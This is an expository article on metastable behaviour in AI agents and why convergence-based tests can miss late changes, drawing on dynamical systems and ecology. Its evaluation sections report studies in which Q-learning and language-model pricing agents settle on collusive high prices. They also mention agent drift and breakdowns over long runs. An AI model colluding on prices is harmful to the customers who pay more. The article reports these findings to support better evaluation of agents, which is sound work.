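# Metastable behaviour in AI agents, and why tests that wait for convergence can miss it

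## What it means for an agent's behaviour to look settled

An AI agent is a system that acts repeatedly in an environment, where each action affects what it encounters next. Some agents are learning algorithms that set prices or play games, and others are language models with tools and a memory. A run is one continuous stretch of an agent's activity, from a start state to a stop or reset. People who test agents mostly want to know how an agent behaves once it has settled, so they usually watch a run until the behaviour stops changing. But behaviour can stay the same for a very long time and then change, even though the task, the surroundings and the program have not changed. In dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems evolve under given rules, the long unchanging phase is known as a long transient or metastable state.

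Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, simulated two simple learning agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated. From one starting point, the agents seemed to settle on cooperation within a few hundred steps and kept cooperating for about two million. Then cooperation broke down, although the payoffs and the learning rule had not changed. After another steady phase, the agents went into oscillations that never stop.

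### States, equilibria and attractors

The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. For the two cooperating learners, the state is four numbers, which are each agent's running estimates of the value of cooperating and the value of defecting. For a language-model agent, the state includes the text the model can currently read (its context), its memory files and any changes it has made to its environment. Parameters are the quantities that stay fixed while the state changes, such as the payoffs and the learning rate, or the model's weights and standing instructions.

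An observer seldom sees the whole state. The visible behaviour of the two learners is a pair of probabilities, one per agent, and many different sets of four estimates give the same pair. Behaviour can therefore stay constant while the underlying state changes. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, warns that algorithms in simulated markets may still be revising their strategies after prices have stabilised. Some of Frick's algorithms learned to punish a rival's price cuts, and they tended to retain this behaviour until their store of past experience was completely filled with identical entries. Steady prices produce identical entries, so a long period of them can erode the learned punishment that keeps prices steady.

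An equilibrium is a state that a system never leaves if left alone. *Transient Phenomena in Ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a ball on an uneven surface. At the bottom of a well, the ball is at a stable equilibrium because it rolls back after a nudge. Balanced on a peak, it is at an unstable equilibrium. Some systems never come to rest. Populations of predators and prey, for example, can repeat a cycle for ever. An attractor is a state or repeating pattern that a system approaches from nearby and then stays in unless disturbed. The bottom of the well is an attractor, but the peak is not. A transient is whatever the system does before it reaches an attractor.

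### When a transient counts as long

Most transients are too brief to be mistaken for settled behaviour. Hastings and colleagues reserve the term "long transient" for a regime with two properties. First, it is only quasi-stable, meaning that the system approaches it quickly and stays for a long time but eventually makes a clear change to another regime. Second, that change takes much less time than the system spent in the regime beforehand. The cooperating learners fit this definition well. They took a few hundred steps to reach the steady phase and stayed in it for about two million steps before an abrupt fall.

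Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, add two conditions. All parameters must stay constant throughout, which rules out any shift that some change in the surroundings brought on. There must also be a parameter that can make the lifetime, meaning the time before the system leaves the regime, as long as one likes. Their simplest example is a system that starts close to an unstable equilibrium. If it starts at distance x₀, its distance after t steps is roughly x₀e^(λt), where the parameters fix the growth rate λ. It therefore reaches a noticeable distance d after

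t = ln(d/x₀) / λ

steps. Suppose d is a thousand times x₀. With λ = 0.01 the system takes about 690 steps to get there, and with λ = 0.0001 about 69,000. As λ shrinks towards zero the lifetime grows without limit. After the first hundred steps neither system has covered even one per cent of the distance, and an observer would have a hard time telling either of them from a system at rest. Similar tuning works near a ghost, the region where an equilibrium has just disappeared and the system still moves very slowly.

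Without the condition on lifetimes, "long" could mean only "longer than the observer was willing to wait". The condition is hard to meet outside mathematics. A language-model agent that works steadily for days and then abruptly changes may satisfy the two-part definition of Hastings and colleagues on observation alone. To show that it also satisfies the definition of Morozov and colleagues, somebody would have to find a setting to vary, hold everything else constant, and show that lifetimes keep growing as the setting changes. Equations establish that cooperation is not an equilibrium for the two learners, but there are no such equations for a language model with a browser and a notes file.

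In the sense that matters for testing, a metastable state is a transient that looks settled and lasts far longer than the system's ordinary fluctuations, then ends. Writers on AI agents often use the word more loosely. *World Model Science* (2026), a study of how errors follow one another in long agent tasks, uses "metastable" to describe the way agents remain in, or move between, correct and incorrect beliefs. Staying and switching are the easier part of metastability to observe.

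Those fluctuations matter because most agents have some randomness in them. Morozov and colleagues show a simulated population with two preferred levels and random noise. The population hovers around one level for a long time, jumps quickly to the other, and later jumps back. Every phase is a transient, and an observer who watches for much less than the lifetime of one phase will mistake the level they see for the final one.

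### What a convergence test checks

A convergence test treats behaviour as settled when some measure changes by less than a set tolerance over a set window. The designer chooses the measure, the tolerance and the window, and each choice makes the test miss some kinds of change.

A well-known test for settled behaviour comes from research on pricing algorithms, and *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) restates it exactly. Two firms each use Q-learning, the same family of algorithm as in the cooperation example, and each algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for every price in every situation. The test passes if, at some point within the first billion periods, the highest-valued price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Passing takes between about 400,000 and several million periods. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed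 Demand Shocks* (2025) applies the same rule to a market with fluctuating demand and reports an average of 2,331,775 periods.

This test is stricter than watching prices because it covers situations that never arise in the market. But it checks only rankings, so an algorithm can pass even if two estimated values move towards each other for all 100,000 periods, as long as they don't cross. The algorithms also try random prices with a probability that shrinks steadily over the run, so the test partly detects the end of experimentation.

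Tests for language models have been much shorter. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices over runs of 300 periods. In their trials with a single seller, prices count as having converged on a price p if the 10th and 90th percentiles of periods 201 to 300 both lie within 5 per cent of p. Each prompt shows the model the last 100 periods, so the test window is just long enough for that history to be replaced once. The model also carries written plans and insights from one period to the next, and a habit that depended on those notes and faded over 500 or 1,000 periods would easily pass the test. For competing sellers, Fish and colleagues average the last 50 periods, and they did the same when they repeated the experiment on GPT-5.2 in February 2026. That is a reasonable way to show that high prices appear quickly, which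 was their question, but it doesn't show what prices would be in period 3,000.

Frick runs his simulations for a fixed number of periods, with no stopping rule, and studies the last 5,000 because he considers stable prices poor evidence that a strategy is final.

### The early verdict and the discarded warm-up

A convergence test can pass while the agent is still in a metastable state, leading the evaluator to report that state as final (an early verdict). Goll and colleagues plot runs of 100,000 steps in which some pairs of agents appear to have converged on cooperation. The pair that cooperated for two million steps would have passed the pricing researchers' test with about 95 per cent of the cooperative phase still to come, provided that cooperation stayed the higher-valued action throughout.

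An evaluator can also go wrong by finding the true end state, whether by waiting for it or calculating it, and discarding everything earlier as warm-up. If the whole deployment takes place within that earlier period, the evaluator has described behaviour that no user will see. This can happen with any transient that outlasts the deployment, even one that doesn't look settled. The problem is well known in ecology, where Morozov and colleagues point out that people who manage ecosystems often plan over periods considerably shorter than the time the system needs to settle.

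Pricing algorithms show how large the mismatch can get. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices changed about once an hour. At that pace, the million periods that Q-learning needs would take 114 years, which Frick describes as "dozens of years". His own faster algorithms need about 50,000 periods, or six years. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. In these simulations, a firm weights profit t periods ahead by 0.95^t, so everything after the hundredth period carries about 0.6 per cent of the total weight, yet the convergence test passes after about 400,000 periods at the earliest.

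Discarding the warm-up is defensible if a firm trains its algorithm offline until it converges, then freezes it before letting it set real prices, because customers are never exposed to the training phase. This defence fails if the agent keeps learning or accumulating memory after deployment. A language model is already trained when it is deployed, but its context and notes are nearly empty at the start of a fresh run, so it also has a warm-up.

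### Test, lifetime and deployment

The mistake an evaluator risks depends on how three durations rank by length: the length of the test, the lifetime of the metastable state, and the length of the deployment, meaning one run without a reset. Calculating the end state counts as a test of infinite length. The table covers cases where the test and the deployment start from the same state.

| Order of durations | What the evaluator sees | What the user meets | Does the test mislead? |
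|---|---|---|---|
| test < lifetime < deployment | only the metastable state | the metastable state, then the change | Yes: an early verdict |
| deployment < lifetime < test | the metastable state and what follows | only the metastable state | Yes, if the evaluator discards the warm-up |
| lifetime longer than both | only the metastable state | only the metastable state | Wrong about the final state, right about the deployment |
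| lifetime shorter than both | the metastable state and what follows | the metastable state and what follows | Only about the opening phase, if the evaluator discards it |

In both of the harmful orders, the lifetime lies between the other two durations, so an evaluator who tests for at least as long as the deployment will last, and keeps the whole record, avoids both mistakes without having to know the lifetime. This holds for a single fixed lifetime, but real lifetimes vary. Goll and colleagues note that timings differ from run to run under identical settings, and Hastings and colleagues note that noise widens the spread, so a hundred copies of one agent may fall into two different rows of the table.

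The comparison also needs a common unit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists several ways to measure the length of a run, including loop iterations, tool calls, tokens and clock time. Its running example lasts 98 agent actions and 22 minutes, but what matters is the only two changes it makes to the outside world, a renamed account and a message to the wrong person. A test that simulates a year in an afternoon may use more tokens than the deployment but run for far fewer hours. The right unit depends on what changes the hidden part of the state, which is often unknown. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that breakdowns in one simulated business showed no clear correlation with the context window filling up, although a full window is an obvious possible cause for language models.

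### Drift with and without a change in conditions

Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour during a run with no matching change in its instructions. The term implies nothing about what caused the change or whether it is for the worse. Other writers use it more narrowly. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses it for degradation in groups of language-model agents, and its headline figure, a 42 per cent fall in task success, is a projection from simulation. *The Horizon Gap* distinguishes goal drift from a decline in accuracy.

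An agent's behaviour can drift because the provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name, a tool starts to return different data, or customers begin to ask for other things. Drift can be evidence of a metastable state only if outside conditions like these stay constant. Morozov and colleagues stress that drift with and without an outside cause can look alike in ecosystems but call for quite different responses, and the same is true of agents. An operator who traces drift to a model update can go back to the old version. If conditions were constant, there is no update to undo, and a restart only returns the agent to the start of the same steady phase.

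The boundary between a system and its surroundings is partly a matter of choice. Hastings and colleagues observe that a slowly changing quantity that looks like an external influence can often be counted as part of the system. For example, an agent's memory file resembles a changed input because it changes what the model reads, but the agent wrote it. The same applies to compaction, the automatic shortening of an agent's earlier history to save space. If the compaction rule stays fixed and the agent's own activity triggers it, a change in behaviour that follows is drift under constant conditions.

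The timing of a sudden shift in behaviour is a weak guide to its cause. Hastings and colleagues warn that such a shift may have no outside cause, or one far in the past. For example, an update in March could remove an equilibrium but leave a ghost that the agent takes until June to pass through. An operator who checks only for changes made in June would miss the update.

Replaying the run gives better evidence. Researchers can restart a software experiment from any earlier point with one thing changed, and Fish and colleagues did this to swap the plans their pricing agents had written. An investigator could likewise restore an agent to its state before the drift, keep the old model version and environment, and see whether the change happens again. This would require many replays, because random sampling makes the timing vary, and a simulated environment, because the agent's inputs depend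 partly on its own actions.

An experiment can give every group of agents the same conditions even though those conditions change over time. *Emergence World* (2026) ran five simulated worlds of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules, tools and starting resources, and the same schedule of weather and news. Only the underlying models differed. This is a sound way to compare models, but the agents still receive new inputs as the news changes. If the agents in one world change their behaviour, the news may be the cause.

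## How a system lingers where an equilibrium has disappeared

One equation with a single variable is enough to show how a system can stall at a place where it no longer has an equilibrium:

dx/dt = m + x²

Here x is the state, dx/dt is its rate of change, and m is a parameter that stays fixed during a run. With small additions, the same equation can also model the main rival explanations for a long steady phase: slow passage near an unstable equilibrium, a hidden slow variable, and chance escape from a true equilibrium.

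### Two equilibria merge and vanish

At an equilibrium the speed is zero. If m is negative, this happens at x = −√(−m) and x = √(−m). *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (Koch and Nandan, 2026) prints the formula without the inner minus sign. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (Koch, Nandan and colleagues, 2024) gives it correctly.

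With m = −0.01, the equilibria lie at −0.1 and 0.1. Between them the speed is negative, so x falls towards −0.1. Outside that range the speed is positive, so x rises. A small push away from −0.1 therefore dies out, while a small push away from 0.1 grows, so −0.1 is stable and 0.1 is unstable.

As m rises towards zero, the two equilibria move closer together, and at m = 0 they merge into one. To the left of this equilibrium x moves towards it, and to the right x moves away. When m is above zero, the speed is positive everywhere, so no equilibrium remains and x can only rise. Mathematicians call this merger a saddle-node bifurcation, where a bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as a parameter crosses a critical value. The rest of the name comes from systems with several variables, where the stable equilibrium is typically a "node" and the unstable one a "saddle", which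 attracts in some directions and repels in others.

The equation applies to many different systems. Hathcock and Sethna (2019), in *Reaction rates and the noisy saddle-node bifurcation*, write the speed of a general system as a power series in x and work out which terms matter close to the merger. Measuring x from the right point removes the linear term, and the cubic and higher terms become negligible on long timescales, leaving only a constant and a squared term. Otherwise unrelated systems therefore slow down in the same way, provided that one direction of motion dominates and the merger is close enough.

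### How long the passage takes

Suppose m is just above zero. At x = 0 the speed is only m, so the system nearly stops, although nothing holds it there. Crossing a short stretch dx takes a time dx/(m + x²), and adding up these times from a starting point a to an end point b gives the formula that Koch and colleagues use:

t = [arctan(b/√m) − arctan(a/√m)] / √m

If the system starts far to the left and ends far to the right, the two arctangents approach −π/2 and π/2, and the whole passage takes

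t = π/√m

Cutting m a hundredfold therefore lengthens the passage tenfold.

A rough argument gives the same law without calculus. The term x² is smaller than m only where x lies within √m of zero, so the slow stretch is about √m wide, and the speed there is about m. Crossing it therefore takes a time of about √m/m, or 1/√m. Morozov and colleagues apply this reasoning to systems with two variables and get the same power of one half in the standard case, but they warn that the law can look different depending on which setting of the system is varied.

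When m = 0.0001, √m = 0.01 and the passage takes about 314 time units. The system takes 200 × arctan(10), or about 294 units, to move from −0.1 to 0.1, and only about 20 to cover the rest of the number line. Half the total time, 157 units, is spent between −0.01 and 0.01. At x = 1 the system moves ten thousand times as fast as at x = 0.

More elaborate models slow down in the same way. *Ghosts of bump attractors in stochastic neural fields* (2015) treats brain tissue as a continuous sheet in which a patch of activity can sustain itself. In its simulations just past the point where the patch loses its equilibrium, the time spent in the bottleneck grows as predicted when the parameter moves closer to that point. Morozov and colleagues ran a two-variable model of oxygen and plankton just past the merger that removed its equilibrium. The oxygen level stayed within 10 per cent of the vanished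 equilibrium from about time 30 to time 300, then collapsed.

### A convergence test in the bottleneck

Now apply a convergence test that passes when x has changed by less than 0.01 over the last 50 time units, again with m = 0.0001. If t counts from a start far to the left, the solution is

x = 0.01 × tan(0.01t − π/2)

and the test first passes at about t = 108. Over the 50 units before that, x has crept from −0.0154 to −0.0054. The test goes on passing until about t = 257, and at t = 314 x runs off to infinity. An evaluator who stopped at the first pass would have seen a third of the passage and reported an end state just below zero, and 207 units later the system would have escaped. In a real system x would not reach infinity, because terms that the equation leaves out would take over and carry the system into some other regime.

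A stricter test helps only if one has some idea of m. When m is 0.0001, a test with a window of 93 units or more never passes. When m is 0.000001, the window has to exceed about 2,750 units to prevent a pass, and the whole passage through the bottleneck lasts 3,142. The original 50-unit test never passes if m is above about 0.00019, where the passage takes less than 227 units, but it wrongly passes in every longer bottleneck.

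### What counts as a ghost

The slow region around x = 0 is a ghost. Mathematicians have no single agreed definition of the term, and Koch and Nandan propose one with three conditions, which apply inside some closed and bounded region of states:

1. The speed has a lowest value in the region, and that value is not zero.
2. No trajectory stays in the region for ever.
3. As the parameters move to some critical setting, the slowest point turns into the merged equilibrium of a saddle-node bifurcation, and no other saddle-node bifurcation is nearer.

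In the worked example, the system moves slowest at x = 0, where its speed is m. Every trajectory leaves the stretch from −0.1 to 0.1 within 294 time units. At m = 0, an equilibrium appears at x = 0.

As Koch and Nandan point out, most long transients probably satisfy the conditions on slowness and eventual departure. Ghosts differ from other long transients in their parent bifurcation, which can't be seen in a single run. To show that an agent's steady phase was a ghost, an investigator would need to find a nearby setting at which the same behaviour is permanent, then show that this behaviour disappears by merging with an unstable counterpart.

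*Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) offers a broader rival definition, in which a ghost need not be close to its bifurcation and can be the remnant of a pattern that changes over time as well as of an equilibrium. The definition relies on non-zero minima of a cost function that the user chooses. Koch and Nandan object that some of these minima also occur in long transients with quite different causes. Their own method, however, can't yet handle the ghosts of repeating patterns.

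A system can linger near a repeating cycle that no longer exists, which matters for agents because they often repeat a routine. In *Noise-induced transitions between coexisting limit cycles beyond saddle-node bifurcations*, Ortega-Piwonka, Used and colleagues (2026) simulate a point that circles the origin at a varying distance. When a parameter b lies between −1.168 and 1.238, the point can settle on either of two circular orbits. At b = −1.2, the larger orbit no longer exists. But a point that starts outside radius 2.64, where that orbit disappeared, still slows its inward drift near that radius. The point keeps circling for a considerable time before it spirals in to the remaining orbit at radius 2.21. A test that only compared each lap with the one before would not detect that the circling was temporary.

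### When one ghost leads to another

A system that leaves one ghost may move to another. Koch and colleagues define a basin for each ghost, which is the set of states that flow into it, and an escape boundary, which is the part of the basin's edge through which trajectories leave. Ghosts form a ghost channel if the escape boundary of each one lies inside the basin of the next. If the last ghost leads back to the first, they form a ghost cycle.

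A system in a ghost channel stays in one steady state, changes quickly, and then stays in another. The new state can be as temporary as the old one, so an evaluator who has seen one metastable state end has no reason to treat the next one as final. The second steady phase of the two Prisoner's Dilemma learners was also temporary, although that alone doesn't show that either phase was a ghost.

Koch and Nandan simulated twelve genes that switch one another on and off, and found a network of more than twelve ghosts. From two of three random starting points, the system ended up cycling forever among three ghosts. From the third, it passed through two ghosts and settled at a stable equilibrium. They had set every gene very close to its own saddle-node bifurcation, which they concede may be too strong an assumption for real gene networks.

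The order of the steady states can depend on how fast the parts of a system respond. Koch and Nandan also simulated two linked climate components, each just past its tipping point, and varied only the response time of one of them. A certain ghost led to one successor when that component was fast, to no other ghost at intermediate speeds, and to a different successor when the component was slow.

### Passing close to a saddle

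A system can also linger near an equilibrium that exists but is unstable. If m = −0.0001, the equilibria are at x = −0.01 and x = 0.01. Adding a second variable y that decays to zero on its own (dy/dt = −y) makes the equilibrium at x = 0.01 a saddle, which attracts along y and repels along x. Small distances from the saddle along x grow at a rate λ = 2√(−m) = 0.02. A system that starts with a large y and with x just above 0.01 therefore approaches the saddle within a few time units and then moves away slowly.

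If x starts a distance δ above the saddle, the departure takes about

t = (1/λ) × ln(0.02/δ)

This is the same kind of logarithm as for a start near any unstable equilibrium, but here the system did not have to start nearby, because the flow along y brought it in. It stays for about 380 time units when δ = 0.00001, and for about 725 when δ is a thousand times smaller. The exact starting point matters much less in a bottleneck. When m = 0.0001, a start at x = −100 takes only ten time units longer than a start at x = −0.1.

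Saddles can also form a loop, called a heteroclinic cycle, in which the path out of each saddle leads to the next. Morozov and colleagues describe one in a model of three species that compete as in rock-paper-scissors. Each time around the loop, the system passes closer to each saddle and stays near it longer, by a constant factor. A convergence test with a fixed window, however long, will eventually pass in such a system, even though the system will later leave the saddle.

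Noise stops this growth because it keeps the system from getting ever closer to the saddles. According to Koch and colleagues, the period of a cycle with noise of strength σ is about |ln σ|/λ, so with λ = 0.02 each halving of the noise adds about 35 time units per saddle. They compared a cycle of three saddles with a cycle of four ghosts, after adjusting the saddles so that both systems spent nearly the same time in each steady state at the lowest noise level. As the noise rose, the saddle cycle sped up, while the ghost cycle kept its average period over a wide range of noise levels. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (Rossi, Budzinski and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless describes heteroclinic cycles as robust against noise. The two accounts are compatible if noise changes the timing of the visits but not their order.

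### A hidden slow variable

Suppose next that m rises slowly from −1, at a small rate ε. At first, x stays close to the stable equilibrium for the current m. That equilibrium disappears when m reaches zero, after 1/ε time units, and x then escapes. With ε = 0.0001, x escapes after about 10,000 units, plus a delay of about 50 while it gets through the bottleneck. The 50-unit convergence test described above passes almost from the start and keeps passing until about t = 9,400.

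Systems like this, with one fast variable and one slow one, are called slow-fast systems, and their steady phases last in proportion to 1/ε. The steady phase can even be misleading about the final outcome. Morozov and colleagues simulate two competing species, one of which responds 500 times more slowly than the other. For the first twenty time units, the eventual sole survivor appears to be dying out.

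An agent's memory file could act as m if it grows a little with every task while the agent's behaviour adapts to it immediately. The behaviour would stay steady as long as the file still allowed an equilibrium. Restarting the agent with the same file would then put it near the end of the steady phase, while restarting it with an empty file would bring back the full steady phase.

Noise has little effect during most of a slow phase, because x sits at a true equilibrium and small disturbances die out. Near the end of the phase, the equilibrium becomes so shallow that a random disturbance can trigger the change early.

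### Escape by chance

The last way a system can linger is by staying near a stable equilibrium until noise drives it away. If m is again fixed at −0.0001 and x starts at the stable equilibrium of −0.01, x stays there forever unless there is noise. Noise makes x jitter around −0.01 until a chance run of pushes carries it past the unstable equilibrium at 0.01.

How long this takes depends on the barrier between the two equilibria. Picture x as the ball on an uneven surface, with the slope giving its speed: the barrier is then a hill of height h = (4/3)(−m)^(3/2). Let g be the strength of the noise, which acting alone would spread x by about g√t over t time units. A formula that the physicist Kramers derived in 1940 then gives an average lifetime of roughly

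t = (π/√(−m)) × e^(2h/g²)

The factor in front of the exponential is the bottleneck law with the sign of m reversed. The exponential makes these lifetimes extremely sensitive to noise. Kramers's formula is accurate only for high barriers, but Hathcock and Sethna derive a version that holds for any barrier. Their formula gives an average lifetime of about 5,300 units with g = 0.001, and about 14 million with half as much noise.

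Their formula also covers positive m, where there is no barrier and the system is in a bottleneck. It depends on the single ratio m/g^(4/3), so in the worked example, where m = 0.0001, noise starts to matter when g is around 0.001. The passage of 314 units shortens only slightly at that noise level, to an average of 306, but it shortens to 128 when g is ten times larger, so the ghost is robust only to weak noise.

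The formula also limits how long, on average, a ghost can delay a noisy system. For any positive m, the average passage time is shorter than at the merger, where it is about 6.3/g^(2/3), or 627 time units for g = 0.001. Without noise, the passage at the merger would never end.

Very long bottlenecks therefore need very fine tuning. A passage of two million time units requires m to be about 2.5 × 10⁻¹², and noise stronger than about 6 × 10⁻⁹ would cut it short on average. The wait for a chance escape reaches 14 million units with m = −0.0001 and noise of 0.0005, which takes far less tuning. An agent's steps don't translate directly into these units, so the numbers are only a guide to proportions. Still, if an agent with visible randomness behaves steadily for a very long time and then changes, a simple ghost seems one of the less likely explanations, unless something keeps the agent close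 to the merger.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

The cause of the delay matters in practice because a system in a bottleneck gets closer to the exit with every step, while a system that leaves by chance is no closer to leaving after a steady year than it was on its first day.

| Cause of the steady phase | Typical lifetime | Effect of halving weak noise | Lifetimes over many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
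| Ghost | π/√m | very small | cluster around one value |
| Saddle | (1/λ) × logarithm of how close the system starts | adds about 0.7/λ, if noise sets the closest approach | vary with how close each run came |
| Slow variable | proportional to 1/ε | very small | cluster, if the slow variable starts at the same value |
| Chance escape | exponential in barrier height over noise | can multiply the lifetime thousands of times | spread widely, with many short stays and a few very long ones |

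The spread of lifetimes is probably the easiest of these to measure, because it only takes many runs from the same start. If runs escape by chance, their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution. With an average of 5,300 units, about one run in six would leave within the first thousand, and one in twenty would still be there after 15,900. A ghost with weak noise can't produce that pattern. But an exponential distribution does not prove that noise is the cause. Rossi and colleagues show that chaotic systems, which are irregular but contain no randomness, can escape metastable states with the same distribution of lifetimes.

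Changing the noise level would distinguish the mechanisms more clearly. Koch and colleagues did this in simulation. A version of their cycle with four true equilibria in place of the ghosts switched only under strong noise, and its period then changed markedly with every further increase. For a language-model agent, the obvious way to change the noise is to adjust the sampling temperature, which sets how often the model picks less likely words. But temperature also changes what the model does on average, so raising it would probably shift m as well as g.

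Near a saddle-node bifurcation, an experimenter can't distinguish a ghost from a saddle by how lifetimes grow as a parameter varies. The saddle's repulsion rate is λ = 2√(−m), so its lifetime grows as 1/√(−m), apart from a logarithmic factor, with the same power as the ghost's. The ghost and the saddle occur on opposite sides of the critical value, but an experimenter who doesn't know that value can't tell which side the system is on.

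How a trajectory leaves can help distinguish a ghost from a saddle. In *Local interaction of two systems with saddle-node bifurcations*, Ashwin, Postlethwaite and Sieber (2026) started a model of two coupled systems from 22,500 evenly spaced points in a square and recorded when and where each trajectory left. Close to a saddle-node bifurcation, trajectories from a large block of starting points took a long time to leave and came out at nearly the same place, because the ghost had funnelled them together. Near a saddle, noise can push a trajectory out on either side. In simulations by Koch and colleagues, trajectories from the same starting point scattered in a chain of saddles but stayed together in a chain of ghosts. However, Koch and Nandan show that where several saddle-node bifurcations coincide, the resulting ghost can send trajectories off in several directions. One ghost in their gene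 network had four such directions.

If the equations are available, there is a more direct way to check for a ghost. In the equation dx/dt = m + x², the gap between two neighbouring trajectories changes at a relative rate of 2x, so it shrinks on the way into the bottleneck and widens on the way out. Close to a saddle, the gap along the repelling direction widens throughout. Koch and Nandan built an algorithm on this difference. It finds the slow points of a trajectory, checks that the trajectory leaves them, and tests whether the gap's rate of change goes from negative to positive. It identified the known ghost in a model of coral and algae and did not flag steady phases due to saddles or slow variables in other test models. Koch and Nandan could not prove that every ghost shows this change of sign, and they warn that noise may hide it by pushing the system back and forth. For an agent without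 equations, the nearest equivalent is to disturb copies of a run slightly and see whether the differences fade or grow.

Whether a system returns to a steady state is weaker evidence for telling a ghost from a well. A system normally passes a ghost once, whereas it can keep switching between two wells by chance indefinitely. But noise can push a system back into a ghost it has left, and Ortega-Piwonka and colleagues found that their simulated point kept returning to the neighbourhood of the vanished orbit. Within a range of settings and noise levels, it spent at least 2 per cent of its time near each of the two radii even though only one orbit still existed. To estimate these shares, they ran 100 simulations per setting and discarded the first half of each. The results agreed closely with theory at high noise but not at low noise, where the system switched so rarely that even very long runs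 had not settled into their long-run proportions.

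## Long transients observed in nature

Ecologists have looked for long transients in real records as well as in models. Hastings and colleagues list thirteen cases, lasting from three weeks for plankton to up to a century for species that die out slowly after losing their habitat. One case, on budworm outbreaks in fir forests, is a model. The others vary widely in how well they show that a steady phase ended by itself. Among the best-known cases, the strongest evidence comes from populations of beetles kept in milk bottles.

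### Flour beetles in an incubator

In *Moving toward an unstable equilibrium* (1998), Cushing, Dennis and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the biologist David Jillson. Jillson started four cultures of flour beetles, each with 75 small larvae and 30 adults, and kept them in a dark incubator at 33°C. He counted the insects and moved them to fresh food every two weeks for 70 weeks.

In one culture, replicate 13, the number of larvae swung up and down from one count to the next. In another, replicate 20, the number stayed low and nearly constant from about week 10 to week 40, then began to swing too, with swings that grew about as large as those in replicate 13. The temperature, light and food supply were the same throughout.

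To explain this, Cushing and colleagues fitted a model of larvae, pupae and adults in which adults eat eggs and pupae, and larvae eat eggs. The model has a saddle equilibrium at about 31 larvae, 16 pupae and 57 adults. Almost every starting population eventually settles into a two-step cycle, with larvae alternating between none and about 266. Near the saddle, one kind of deviation shrinks by a fifth every two weeks, while another grows by a factor of 1.76 and changes sign each time. A population can therefore approach the equilibrium and then move away in widening swings.

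Cushing and colleagues checked for this by measuring the population's distance from the saddle and the angle between its movement and the direction in which the saddle repels. In replicate 20, the distance shrank until shortly before week 40 and then grew, while the movement gradually aligned with the repelling direction, as the model predicts. Replicate 13 showed no such pattern over those weeks. Both cultures had apparently passed near the saddle at the start, but around week 10 a chance disturbance sent replicate 20 back towards it, and it stayed nearby for longer the second time.

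The model was fitted to the same four cultures it explains, which is weaker support than a successful prediction of new data. Hastings and colleagues give the duration as 15 generations, or 70 weeks, but that is the length of the whole experiment. The steady phase lasted about 30 weeks, which is six or seven generations at the same rate.

Even so, a 20-week study of replicate 20 that began in week 15 would have found a steady population. Cushing and colleagues warn that a short record can show a population approaching an equilibrium even when that equilibrium is unstable. Here the second bottle shows the instability, because the same species under the same conditions didn't stay near the equilibrium.

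### Lakes, voles and fish

Outside the laboratory, conditions vary, so external causes are much harder to rule out. Hastings and colleagues describe a study of about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands, where a temporary fall in water level had helped plants grow and the water clear. When the water rose again, some lakes turned turbid at once, while others stayed clear for more than four years. Hastings and colleagues attribute the delay to a ghost of the clear state. That is plausible, but the lakes differed, and some may have stayed clear longer because clear water was stable there until something disturbed it.

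Voles in northern Europe are known for regular cycles of boom and bust. In northern Sweden, large cycles gave way to nearly constant numbers. Hastings and colleagues put the duration at about 30 years, or 60 vole generations, but the Swedish series they plot covers only about 30 years and includes the change, so neither phase can have lasted that long within it. *Dampening prey cycle overrides the impact of climate change* reports that field voles in Kielder Forest in the UK switched from large to small fluctuations in the mid-1990s.

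The same paper describes vole cycles weakening throughout Europe, which makes it harder to call the old cycles a long transient. If each population had left a metastable state on its own, there would be no obvious reason for them to do so at around the same time, so a shared cause such as climate looks more likely. Climate doesn't explain everything, though, because in two other places a three-year cycle disappeared in the mid-1990s and came back about five years later, even as winters kept getting milder. According to *Insights From Observations and Large‐Scale Field Experiments on Vole Population Cycles*, the exact mechanism behind the cycles is still unknown after a century of research, though predators are a leading candidate. Until ecologists agree on what drives the cycles, they will find it hard to tell whether the cycles ended without an external cause.

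The Scotian Shelf, off Canada's east coast, is the most disputed of these cases. By the early 1990s, overfishing had caused stocks of cod and other large bottom-living fish to collapse. Strict fishing limits followed, but the old ecosystem did not return. Small forage fish such as herring dominated instead, and their biomass peaked at ten times its level before the collapse. Frank, Petrie and colleagues (2011) argued in *Transient dynamics of an altered large marine ecosystem* that this state was temporary. On their account, the forage fish multiplied until they ran short of zooplankton, the tiny animals they feed on. As the forage fish declined, first the zooplankton and then the large predators began to recover. The dominance of forage fish had looked settled, even though their numbers fluctuated widely.

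Critics objected to both the mechanism and the data. *Towards a more balanced view of marine ecosystems* (2012) argues that climate governs the lower levels of the food web in these waters, and that a decade of observations contradicts the chain of effects from cod down to plankton. If so, the ecosystem may simply have been responding to slow external change. Another hypothesis was that forage fish only appeared to surge because herring, with the cod gone, spent more time near the seabed, where survey trawls would catch more of them. Frank, Leggett and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Irruptive prey dynamics following the groundfish collapse in the Northwest Atlantic* and found no sign that cod numbers affected the depth at which herring and sand lance lived, which answers the objection about trawls but not the one about climate.

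Hastings and colleagues list the Scotian Shelf as having switched back to bottom-living fish after about 20 years, but the 2011 paper describes a return that was still under way. It also suggested that this was good news for other collapsed fisheries. Cod in the neighbouring management area have shown little sign of recovery so far. *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* estimates a spawning stock of 2,666 tonnes in 2025, less than a quarter of the official limit of 11,150 tonnes. However, that stock is still fished, so it is not a clean test of whether other collapsed fisheries can recover.

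### Looking for a trigger

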